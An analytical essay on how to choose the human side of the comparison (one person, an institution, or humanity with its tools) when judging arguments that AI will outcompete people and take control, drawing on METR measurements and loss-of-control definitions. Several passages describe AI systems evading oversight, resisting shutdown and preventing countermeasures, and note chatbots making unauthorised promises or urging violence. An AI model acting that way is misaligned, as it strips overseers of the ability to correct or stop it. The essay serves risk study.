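# Choosing the unit of comparison when asking whether AI outcompetes humans

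## The question and the three units of comparison

Loss of control through inferiority is the argument that AI systems could, in the long run, end human influence over the future by becoming far better than people at making decisions. The name and the standard statement come from AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki entry by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart. AI Impacts is a research group that studies where AI is heading, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, which means human extinction or a drastic and lasting loss of human influence. The entry's five steps are roughly as follows.

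1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. Most decisions will therefore go to AI systems, at least where competence matters.
3. AI systems will often also be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their better decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
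5. If humans do not control the future, the future will be bad by human values.

The entry uses driving as its example. Driving by hand may soon be a disadvantage and then become rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use their own judgement. The first four steps are about whether humans or AI systems do better at particular tasks, and what follows from that. Step 5 depends on what AI systems would do once they had control, and a reader can accept or reject it separately.

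AI Impacts lists one main counterargument: people do not generally become disempowered by possessing software that is far superior to them, even if the software makes many "decisions" while carrying out their will. The owner of a chess program, for example, loses nothing by being unable to beat it. This objection challenges the move from step 2 to step 4, and it works as long as the software carries out the owner's will, but the owner may not be able to tell whether it does. The same entry quotes a 2023 comparison by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Interviews, work trials and references do not show him which candidates have his interests at heart and which merely seem reasonable, and owning the company does not help him much. The counterargument also does not address step 3, since it assumes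 that the software does only what its owner wants.

### Which humans?

Step 1 compares AI systems with "humans" and does not specify which ones. The people whom AI Impacts quotes as probable supporters of the argument fill the gap in different ways. Cotra's heir is a single person, and her story stipulates that he has no adult allies. Paul Christiano, writing in 2014, described a world in which machines do nearly all productive work, management and investment included, so the human side is everybody. Richard Ngo, in 2024, imagined AI assistants that take on more and more responsibility until they are effectively in control of large corporations. There, what changes hands is an organisation. (Young puts 80% on average on these people endorsing the argument for which the entry quotes them.)

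AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* illustrates the shorter version of the argument with a picture of the coronation of Henry VI, a child king who had full official power and was surrounded by far more competent advisers. This example again compares one person with others, in this case a whole court.

The second counterargument on the list has the same gap. It is that companies are more competent than individual humans, yet humans avoid being overpowered by them. In the same way, people could keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make the systems compete for their business. AI Impacts does not explain what protects the individual from the company. Presumably rival companies, courts and regulators provide much of that protection, in which case the contest is not between one customer and one company.

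The same list includes a related objection to another argument, which treats AI as a second intelligent species. Humans may dominate other animals more because they communicate and store what they learn in culture and artefacts than because each human is clever. If so, an AI system could be cleverer than any living person and still be less capable than people collectively.

Official definitions do not settle which person or group AI should be compared with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped prepare, defines artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses "human performance" on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the outcome of a May 2026 meeting of scientists, companies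 and governments, requires that it do most cognitive work "as well as humans". It reserves "superintelligence" for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. Human level could be that of a typical adult, the best expert in the field or a laboratory of 300 people. Casper and Mindermann warn that authors use non-equivalent definitions and that their own apply only within their document.

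Judging step 1 requires choosing a unit of comparison, meaning whatever AI is compared with on the human side. Three units cover most of the claims: a single person, an institution, and humanity together with its AI tools. An institution is an organised group of people, such as a company, an agency or a state, that sets goals and acts on them.

### A clerk, a bank and a banking system

Suppose a firm builds an AI system to buy and sell government bonds. This example is only meant to show what changes when we change the human side of the comparison.

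The first case is a clerk on a bank's bond desk who quotes prices to customers by telephone. An AI system quotes faster, at lower cost and with fewer mistakes, so it has all three forms of superiority that AI Impacts names (speed, cheapness and quality of thought). Step 1 holds. Step 2 probably holds too, and the bank gives the clerk's decisions to the system. AI Impacts writes that decisions "will probably be allocated to AI systems", without saying who allocates them. The clerk has lost decisions and perhaps a job, but the bank may be able to reverse its choice next year, so we can't yet conclude anything about step 4.

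The human side can also be the bank itself, including its dealers, risk officers, lawyers and software. The clerk's slowness is then no longer a handicap, because the bank can buy fast machines. If the bank can license the new system, it also benefits from the system's low cost. It can also cap its dealings with the system's owner, or leave the bond market. To outcompete the bank, the system would have to do the bank's whole job, which is to earn money on bonds over years, with other people's capital and within the law, better than the bank does with everything at its disposal.

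Perhaps it can. But if a rival bank owns the system and takes all the customers, the first bank has lost to another institution with better software, and people still run the winner. To reach step 4, one would have to show that the people at the winning bank had lost control too.

The largest unit contains both banks, all the other banks, and the regulators, each with its own AI. Their task is to maintain a bond market that serves the purposes they set for it, which does not require them to trade bonds better than the system does. They can demand records, use AI to look for manipulation, or halt trading. Because no one outside this unit can reassign its decisions, people can lose control of those decisions only if they give it up or AI systems take it.

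Both sides now have AI, so the question becomes whether AI acting by itself does better than people working with AI. The trading system's record against clerks is poor evidence on that. Humanity, the largest unit, could still be outcompeted. Its members often do not act together, since banks compete with each other and regulators answer to different governments. Their AI tools may also be late, weak or bought from the firm that built the trading system.

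A result for one unit therefore does not carry over to another. A system that beats every clerk may still lose to a bank. And the banking system can keep firm control of the bond market while clerks lose their livelihoods and small banks close.

### What the terms mean

To outcompete someone is to do better at a stated task, under stated limits of time, money and tools. The limits belong in the definition because the result might be different if the clerk had an hour for each quote, or had the bank's software. Bengio and colleagues similarly treat capabilities as the tasks that a human or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Speed is the clearest example of how performance depends on conditions. AI Impacts discusses a separate argument that events could become too fast for human choice, and replies that the pace at which humans can take part is not fixed,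 since AI will probably speed up human participation as well.

Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. Casper and Mindermann define it nearly the same way, adding that it makes plans and copes with uncertain outcomes.

An AI tool, by contrast, is a system that a person directs piece by piece and whose output changes nothing until the person acts on it. (In the definition of an agent, "tools" means programs that the agent itself operates.) The same model can serve as either. A bond model that shows a dealer a suggested price is a tool. If the bank lets the model place orders overnight, the model becomes an agent, even though its skill hasn't changed. The distinction affects the comparison because AI tools count on the human side, while agents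 acting on their own count on the AI side.

A human-AI team is a set of people and AI systems that produce one result together, such as the dealer and the pricing model. Some teams keep a "human in the loop", which Bengio and colleagues use to mean that people retain the authority to decide, by reviewing and approving actions before the system carries them out. Other teams give people much less control, but a dealer who sees the list of trades only the next morning is still part of the team.

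Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. They reserve the term for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems end up outside "anyone's control" and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In their main text, the last condition is that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A trading program that malfunctions for an hour before the exchange stops it does not meet this definition.

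A system that the clerk cannot stop but the bank can does not meet this definition either, because the definition says "anyone's". The conclusion of step 4 therefore concerns the largest unit, even when the comparison behind step 1 concerned a clerk, and someone has to supply the steps in between. Other definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which again leaves "humans" unspecified. In the broad sense that suits step 4, control can mean the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition focuses on people, as does *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which focuses less on what AI systems can do than on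 what humans cannot.

### Two ways to lose control

Loss of control is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. It is passive when people stop exercising control. Bengio and colleagues describe the passive form as broad adoption of AI that undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decision-making or other important functions of society. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' judgement as two reasons why people would hand over important decisions.

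Authors differ on which forms they count as loss of control. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, includes both. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter on loss of control to the active form and discuss some passive scenarios under risks to human autonomy. Readers who use a judgement about likelihood from any of these works should check which form the judgement covers.

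The two forms of loss of control correspond to two steps of the inferiority argument. In step 2, decisions go to AI because it is better at them, which leads to passive loss of control. In step 3, AI systems make decisions that nobody gave them, which leads to active loss. The shorter version in AI Impacts' list drops step 3, so it covers only passive loss.

"Outcompeting" also plays a different role on each route. On the passive route, an AI system only has to be good enough, or cheap enough, for people to prefer it, and does not have to defeat anyone who resists. Competition can then push others to adopt it. A bank that keeps its human dealers may lose customers to one that does not, and each bank can then delegate for sensible reasons until all of them have delegated more than any would have chosen. AI Impacts lists this trap, in which groups end up in situations that no member would pick,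 as a separate argument. Its slow, society-wide form is called gradual disempowerment.

On the active route, the system faces opponents, who are whoever would try to stop it. Bengio and colleagues say that a system would need, among other things, to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and prevent its deployers and others from taking countermeasures. Those are the tasks on which to compare the system with its opponents. Skill at trading bonds is relevant only so far as it helps with them.

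### The order of the steps

Judging a claim that AI outcompetes humans and that humans will therefore lose control starts with who is supposed to lose control, and of what, because that determines which unit the conclusion is about. If the evidence compares AI with one person, the next question is whether an institution would have done better. The third comparison puts humanity and its AI tools on the human side. The AI side must then be specified as either one model or an AI collective, meaning many agents or copies of one model working on a shared task. Forecasting and persuasion have enough measurements to test these choices with numbers.

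If AI does better than people alone, the next question is whether people still add anything to a human-AI team. If they add nothing to the work itself, they may still be able to check it, so the next test is whether people with AI help can catch the errors or misconduct of a system stronger than they are. People can come to depend on such help until they can no longer check, replace or stop using the AI without losses they couldn't bear. This dependence needs its own test. Researchers can judge whether anyone has lost control, and whether they could get it back, only after these tests.

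## Deciding who would lose control, and of what

An analyst should decide who would lose control, and of what, before comparing performance, because the comparison should test the party the conclusion is about, at the thing it would lose control of.

Suppose an AI system plans parcel routes better than any dispatcher. If the worry is that a dispatcher will lose control of how she earns her living, the right comparison is between the AI and one person. If the worry is that the delivery company will no longer get parcels to customers on time, the right comparison is with the whole company, including its drivers and software. If the worry is that people will no longer be able to supply cities with food, neither comparison is much use.

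What the party controls matters as much as who it is. The dispatcher may lose control of the routes but keep control of her income if the company moves her to another job. A test of route planning is evidence only about whether she would lose control of the routes.

### What being in control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell, defines control in the broad sense, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Someone who wins a fair lottery wasn't in control of winning either, because nobody can do it reliably. In their account, a goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states, such as any office temperature between 18 and 22 degrees.

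A person, a company or a group as loose as a research community can set the goal. Chin and colleagues call the means of reaching it a "system", which can include other people. A delivery company's system consists of its lorries, drivers, managers, pay rules and any AI tools its people direct.

Control then has four requirements.

1. Setting and resetting goals. A tourist who finds the road to the airport jammed can try another route, book a later flight or call off the trip. If she can't let go of the original route, she misses the flight and may lose the whole holiday.
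2. A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A lorry driver can lose control because low sun blinds him, because he is drunk, or because his brakes fail. One break anywhere in the loop is enough.
3. Enough capacity to meet disturbances. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requirement "requisite variety" in 1956, and it covers speed and number as well as strength.
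4. Sub-goals that serve the main goal. If a driver steals his lorry and its load, the company loses control of that delivery, although the lorry runs perfectly and the driver gets exactly what he wanted.

On the third requirement, Chin and colleagues distinguish the capacity a party has from the capacity it will use. A heater strong enough to handle a blizzard can still fail in one if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, when humans are compared with AI, a regulator that has the legal power to halt trading but is unwilling to use it should get little credit for that power.

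Being worse at a task than someone else does not by itself break any of the four requirements. A delivery company's managers may all drive worse than its drivers, but the company still controls its deliveries if the drivers' goals fit its own and it can notice when they don't. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who controls a herd without controlling each sheep. These examples support AI Impacts' counterargument that people who own superior software do not generally become disempowered.

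However, the framework also adopts Roger Conant and Ashby's result that a decision-maker needs a good model of what they are trying to influence. Shepherds have an adequate model of sheep, but it is much less clear that people could have one of an AI system far more capable than they are. In an account by Aguirre (2025), summarised by Barrett and colleagues, such a system ends up controlling the people who were supposed to control it.

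### Whose control, and at which level

Chin and colleagues distinguish three scales of control: individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. An individual runs the whole loop alone. A coordinated group consists of people or smaller groups with their own goals, and can be anything from a small firm to a state. These scales match the three units of comparison, so we can choose the unit by identifying whose control is at stake.

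Goals also have levels. Companies pursue strategic goals, such as staying profitable, through more detailed ones, such as getting a lorry out by six. The level of a goal depends on whose it is. Hiring one driver is a routine operational goal for a delivery company, but the job may be a large part of the driver's life plans.

One event can therefore cause different parties to lose very different things. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost control of the ship and then his life. Some of the surviving passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but still achieved their higher goals of staying alive and reaching America. Saying only that "control was lost" leaves out these differences. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

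### Control over the AI itself

Most published definitions are narrower and concern whether people can constrain an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) collects a range of them. RAND, an American research organisation, describes situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers, among other things, a system that deviates from the rules of its human designers or operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), describes a system that has strayed so far from its authorised limits that "the human operator" can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or restore a safe state.

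In all three definitions, people lose control of the AI, but the definitions differ on which people. The Institute's definition is about the operator, so a system can meet it without meeting Bengio and colleagues' requirement that it be outside "anyone's" control.

"Loss of control" and "losing control of" a goal can each happen without the other. "Loss of control" on its own keeps its strict sense, which is about the AI. Someone "loses control of" a goal, as Chin and colleagues use the phrase, when they can no longer set it or reliably reach it.

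In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow. The airline failed to control what its chatbot told customers, but it could still fly them to their destinations. The opposite case, in which people lose control of a goal while the AI does as its users ask, matters more for judging the inferiority argument.

Courts are an example. AI has made fake evidence easy to produce, but checking evidence still takes a lot of work. If enough fakes arrive, a court can no longer reliably decide cases on the true facts. This can happen without any AI taking over the court, even if the systems that made the fakes followed their users' instructions exactly. In terms of the four requirements, the disturbances exceed the court's capacity.

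*International AI Safety Report* (2025) would not count the flooded court as loss of control. It describes loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario and names two requirements for the commonly discussed versions. Some AI systems would need abilities, well beyond those of 2025 systems, that let them undermine human control, and they would have to use those abilities, whether by design or through a technical fault. A court flooded with fakes can lose control without either condition being met, and even without an AI that judges cases better than a judge. People can therefore lose control to AI without being outcompeted at their own task. The useful comparison here is between the volume of fakes and what the court can check with its experts, rules and software.

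### The mismatch error

The mismatch error is drawing a conclusion about one party's control from evidence about another's. One form of it generalizes from a person to humanity. In 2021 a 19-year-old man, urged on by an AI companion, approached the Queen's residence with a crossbow, intending to kill her. Chin and colleagues use the case to show how a person's goals can drift away from values he would otherwise hold. Even if they are right about him, it does not follow that humanity is losing the ability to set its goals.

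Small losses can add up. A delivery company can replace one lost lorry, but an earthquake that stops most of its drivers may stop the company too. An argument that humanity will lose control because individuals do therefore needs an estimate of how many people are affected, a reason to expect that they will fail together, and a reason why others could not take their place. A single chatbot conversation provides none of these, but a recommendation system that shifts millions of people in the same direction might.

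It is also a mistake to infer that employees keep control because their employer does. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In its first month, the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for people. Klarna cut staff. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire.

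Klarna, as an institution, could notice the problem and reverse its decision, so it kept control of its customer service at the level that mattered most to it. Whether a particular agent could get her job back, or had found another in the meantime, is a separate question. A decision that the company can undo in a year may end her career. The case also shows the need to specify what someone would lose control of. The early figures measured speed on simple queries, but Klarna needed good service on all queries.

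States can present the same problem. A government that uses AI to restrict speech may gain control at its citizens' expense, and an official who reports that "humans remain in charge" would be right about the government. Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can also lose control together, for instance when many companies depend on an AI service that fails.

### Why humanity is a hard case

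Humanity has no explicit objectives and, in the words of Chin and colleagues, "no defined locus of authority". Nobody designed its loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. Engineering methods are not much help yet. Barrett and colleagues model AI and the people around it as a controller that keeps a process within safe limits, but they began with simple structures and have not fully covered systems without a single controller.

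Humanity has some protection because it has no central authority for an AI to capture. Civilisation has also been resilient because its many peoples and institutions tend to fail for unrelated reasons. This second protection weakens when they all rely on the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs.

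The drawback is that nobody is responsible for noticing when many sensible local decisions to delegate add up to an outcome no one wanted, and nobody can simply take the decisions back on humanity's behalf.

Humanity has had control over at least some goals, although some critics say it never had any control to lose. People detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and made the bans work, and the layer has been gradually recovering. Humanity's record on preventing wars or epidemics is much worse. Anyone who claims that AI will take control from humanity should therefore name a goal that people could reliably reach before.

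The ozone case also suggests how to include humanity as one side of a comparison. Humanity never acts as a single body, but in practice we can represent it by the institutions that could act together on the goal in question, including their AI tools and their disagreements.

AI may also affect how humanity's goals form. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made their political attitudes more conservative. The change lasted after they returned to a chronological feed. This is decent evidence that a ranking system can shift individuals' attitudes, but treating it as evidence about humanity would repeat the mismatch error unless similar studies found shifts in the same direction across many platforms and countries.

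Typical questions call for the following units.

| Question | Scale of control | Unit on the human side | What would not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this dispatcher lose her livelihood? | Individual | The dispatcher, with the tools she can get | The company still delivers on time |
| Can a patient still choose her treatment when AI advises her doctor? | Individual | The patient, with the advice open to her | The hospital can switch the AI off |
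| Can a court still tell genuine evidence from fakes? | Coordinated group | The court, with its experts, rules and software | One judge cannot spot fakes unaided |
| Can a company still give good service after automating it? | Coordinated group | The company, with its remaining staff and its suppliers | The AI answers simple queries faster than an employee |
| Can anyone still stop this AI system? | Humanity | Everyone who could act against it, with their own AI | Its operator cannot stop it |
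| Can people still agree on a worldwide limit and enforce it? | Humanity | The institutions that would have to act together, with their AI | One company has lost a market to AI |

### Is the definition too broad?

Chin and colleagues accept that, on their definition, loss of control happens all the time. It includes people missing trains, companies damaging goods, governments losing elections and societies suffering epidemics. A critic can reply that if a missed train counts, "humans will lose control" is true but hardly worth saying. Stix and colleagues worry that the lack of a clear definition will encourage "crying wolf" over minor events, which would make people sceptical of the serious threat.

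Definitions that focus on the AI can have the same problem. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails technically counts as loss of control.

One remedy is to restrict the term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of Bengio and colleagues because it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks, which need a different kind of response from other incidents. That is sensible for emergency planning but too narrow for the inferiority argument. The definition would not cover a world in which a few companies keep firm command of their AI systems while everyone else loses all influence, because those systems would not be outside "anyone's" control.

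Chin and colleagues propose asking each time whose control has failed, and at what level. Someone who misses a train usually takes the next one and keeps control of the journey. A lorry that skids may recover, or it may crash and kill the driver, and the failure reaches his highest goals only in the second case. Chin and colleagues compare this distinction to mathematical stability, which separates disturbances that die down from those that grow. On this view, ordinary failures are no cause for alarm so long as people can recover from them.

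This deals with the missed train but leaves much to judgement. The framework deliberately sets no general standard for how attainable a goal must be or how reliably someone must reach it, and the level of a goal depends on the observer. Stix and colleagues offer something closer to a measure, grading events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and their example is human extinction.

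Their scale is more helpful for sudden accidents than for slow change, because they leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain. A society whose members gradually stop directing their own institutions, without any single damaging event, has no clear place on the scale.

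## Comparing AI with one person or with an institution

Most published measurements of AI ability compare a model with one person. The best known is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, at around 110 minutes.

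### What a time horizon measures

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from trial runs.) Agents then make six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the task's length. In simplified form the curve is

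p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a model with an eight-hour horizon would be that reliable only on two-hour tasks.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

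Time horizons have since become too long for METR's original tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot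 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The week in a one-week time horizon is one person's working week. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be trivially split, as when someone debugs a complex system and each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could easily share them out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents. These choices make sense for measuring a task's difficulty, but they leave out dividing and coordinating work, the main things a company can do that a single employee can't. A one-week horizon is therefore very weak evidence about how AI would compare with a software company given the same week.

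Definitions of general AI often move from comparing AI with one person to comparing it with an institution. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) replaces the vague phrase "human-level AI" with several levels. The lower levels compare AI with an average person and then with a typical expert. "Full" AGI would do roughly all intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person can do, and Aguirre likens it to the combined intelligence of many such experts. Superintelligence would outperform collective human expertise.

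An AI system that matches the best specialist in each of fifty fields doesn't necessarily match the fifty specialists as a group, since they can all work at once and notice one another's mistakes, but fifty copies of the system might.

### Whose skill, how much time and what cost

METR warns that its task lengths probably exaggerate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job, because the people it hires come to each task with little context. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. If the engineer who maintains the program would need only thirty minutes for that task, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a thirty-minute horizon by her standard. Witkin makes the more serious complaint that METR's human sample is very small and biased towards its researchers' peers. This matters most for the absolute figures. The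 trend is less affected because METR measures every model against the same human times, but it would also be distorted if the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

The time limit can determine whether AI appears to outcompete human experts. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with a continuous score, so that people and agents could keep improving their results as they spent more time. Agents outperformed human experts under short time limits but fell behind under long ones. The 2024 models are long out of date, but the pattern has reappeared with newer ones.

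In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

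To estimate the human side, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six AI models on the problem, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains of the two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the human rate, the roughly $10,000 METR allowed for a run would buy a speed improvement of about 4%.

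METR calls its estimate of human costs highly uncertain. The estimate also covers only labour, while computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Spending more on the agents made them only slightly faster. A more economical set-up would have made them cheaper, though METR doubts it would have changed the horizons much.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. That figure is compatible with the speedrun result because the two describe different kinds of work. METR's time-horizon tasks have a pass mark, and an agent that reaches it can stop. The speedrun is open-ended, and its contributors had already found the easier improvements. AI can therefore be cheaper than a programmer on tasks with a pass mark without being cheaper on open-ended work like the speedrun.

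### When to compare AI with one person

One person is the right unit of comparison when only one person can stop the AI's action from taking effect. Suppose an agent rewrites part of a hospital's billing software overnight, and one engineer has twenty minutes in the morning to approve or reject the change. The outcome depends on whether she can spot a bad change in that time with the tools she has at hand. The hospital's other engineers can help only if its procedures involve them. A time horizon is only indirect evidence here, since it measures the ability to do the work, and reviewing the work may be easier.

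The same unit fits when an employer considers replacing a worker, and the baseline is that worker, with her wage and her knowledge of the job. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's daily work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that systems handle much shorter tasks in real workplaces than on the benchmark. If he is right, an employer who relied on METR's chart would replace people too early.

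A result for one person misleads when the conclusion is about what an organisation can do. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports two findings from METR's 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic in 2026. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at only about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

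Some of the gap may come from the measurements. The twelvefold figure rests on informal polls and interviews about the newest model, while the other figure covers a year in which staff mostly had weaker models. Benchmark points are also not a unit of productivity. Even so, nobody could have calculated the company's rate of progress by multiplying its employees' self-reports, because research at a company also depends on computing power, the order in which experiments finish, and which projects managers choose.

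### What a group adds

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that one person is the wrong standard for claims about power. The usual case for existential risk assumes that a system more intelligent than one person will outcompete humans in general. Grace replies that human power rests mostly on shared and stored knowledge, a point from AI Impacts' list. In Grace's example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can have drinks brought to him from other continents. Bob owes this mostly to the intelligence of other people, past and present, and to the banks and communications that let them work together.

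On this view, extra intelligence in one individual changes less than one might expect. Someone twice as clever as everybody else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace says that someone who expects an AI slightly cleverer than a person to invent better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

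Grace mentions an exception in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either, and the first AI that can has passed all of society by being only slightly better than its best member. So the difference between a person and an institution depends on how people's efforts combine in the task. An institution is far ahead of any of its members when efforts add up, as in building a bomb or running a hospital, but it may be barely ahead when the best single attempt decides the result. Forecasting teams are in between, because averaging forecasts can cancel some of the errors.

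Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at drawing on humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, both of which help make societies strong. She expects their disadvantages to be mostly social. They may have no property, legal rights or official positions, and the money they earn may go to their owners, though people could change any of that. She also thinks the quantity of AI matters. Systems that are together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably can.

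### Corporations as a test case

Grace then restates the case for AI risk with corporations in place of AI systems. In this version, corporations pursue goals, but nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want, and profit is a poor substitute. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, so power and resources can be expected to flow to them until they control the future. This conclusion seems too strong, since people generally regard corporations as a source of serious problems but not as a threat to human existence. If some feature makes corporations less dangerous, such as being made up of humans, anyone arguing for AI risk should identify that feature and show that AI lacks it.

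AI Impacts' counterargument about companies and their customers relies on the same observation, but Grace uses it more carefully, to test whether the argument has left something out. Some of her critics dispute the observation itself, saying it is too early to call corporations harmless because they are the organisations building advanced AI.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, objects to the comparison for a different reason. In a one-line reply to Grace, he wrote that humans can't "stack" into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, someone should take care to give those corporations good values. On his view, a company of ten thousand people still has only human-level intelligence, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a superintelligent AI would behave.

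Whether Soares's objection works depends on how much intelligence the argument requires. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Soares is right by that standard, because existing companies are current cognitive systems and so cannot qualify. But the argument that Grace criticises is about "superhuman" AI, which she defines as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Companies meet that lower standard at many tasks, such as designing, building and certifying an airliner, which no individual could do.

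The corporate comparison is therefore a good reply to the claim that slightly superhuman AI would be enough to take control, but a poor one to arguments about AI far more capable than every institution. Soares's objection is strongest for tasks where adding people doesn't make up for limited individual ability. For example, a company with ten thousand mediocre mathematicians may never solve the problem of difficulty 10.

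### Would copies work together better than employees?

A second reply is that although corporations are superhuman in some ways, a group of AI systems would be a much better organisation. Employees pursue their own careers, pass information slowly through layers of management and sometimes leak secrets. Copies of one AI model could share information almost at once, and might all work towards the same goal. According to Aguirre, AI systems don't tire, people can copy them together with any expertise they have acquired and speed them up by adding computing power, and the copies can communicate at machine speed.

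The claims about speed and copying are fairly safe. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running another copy of a model takes only more hardware, whereas training another surgeon takes years. Copying is a large advantage when a job consists of many separate pieces.

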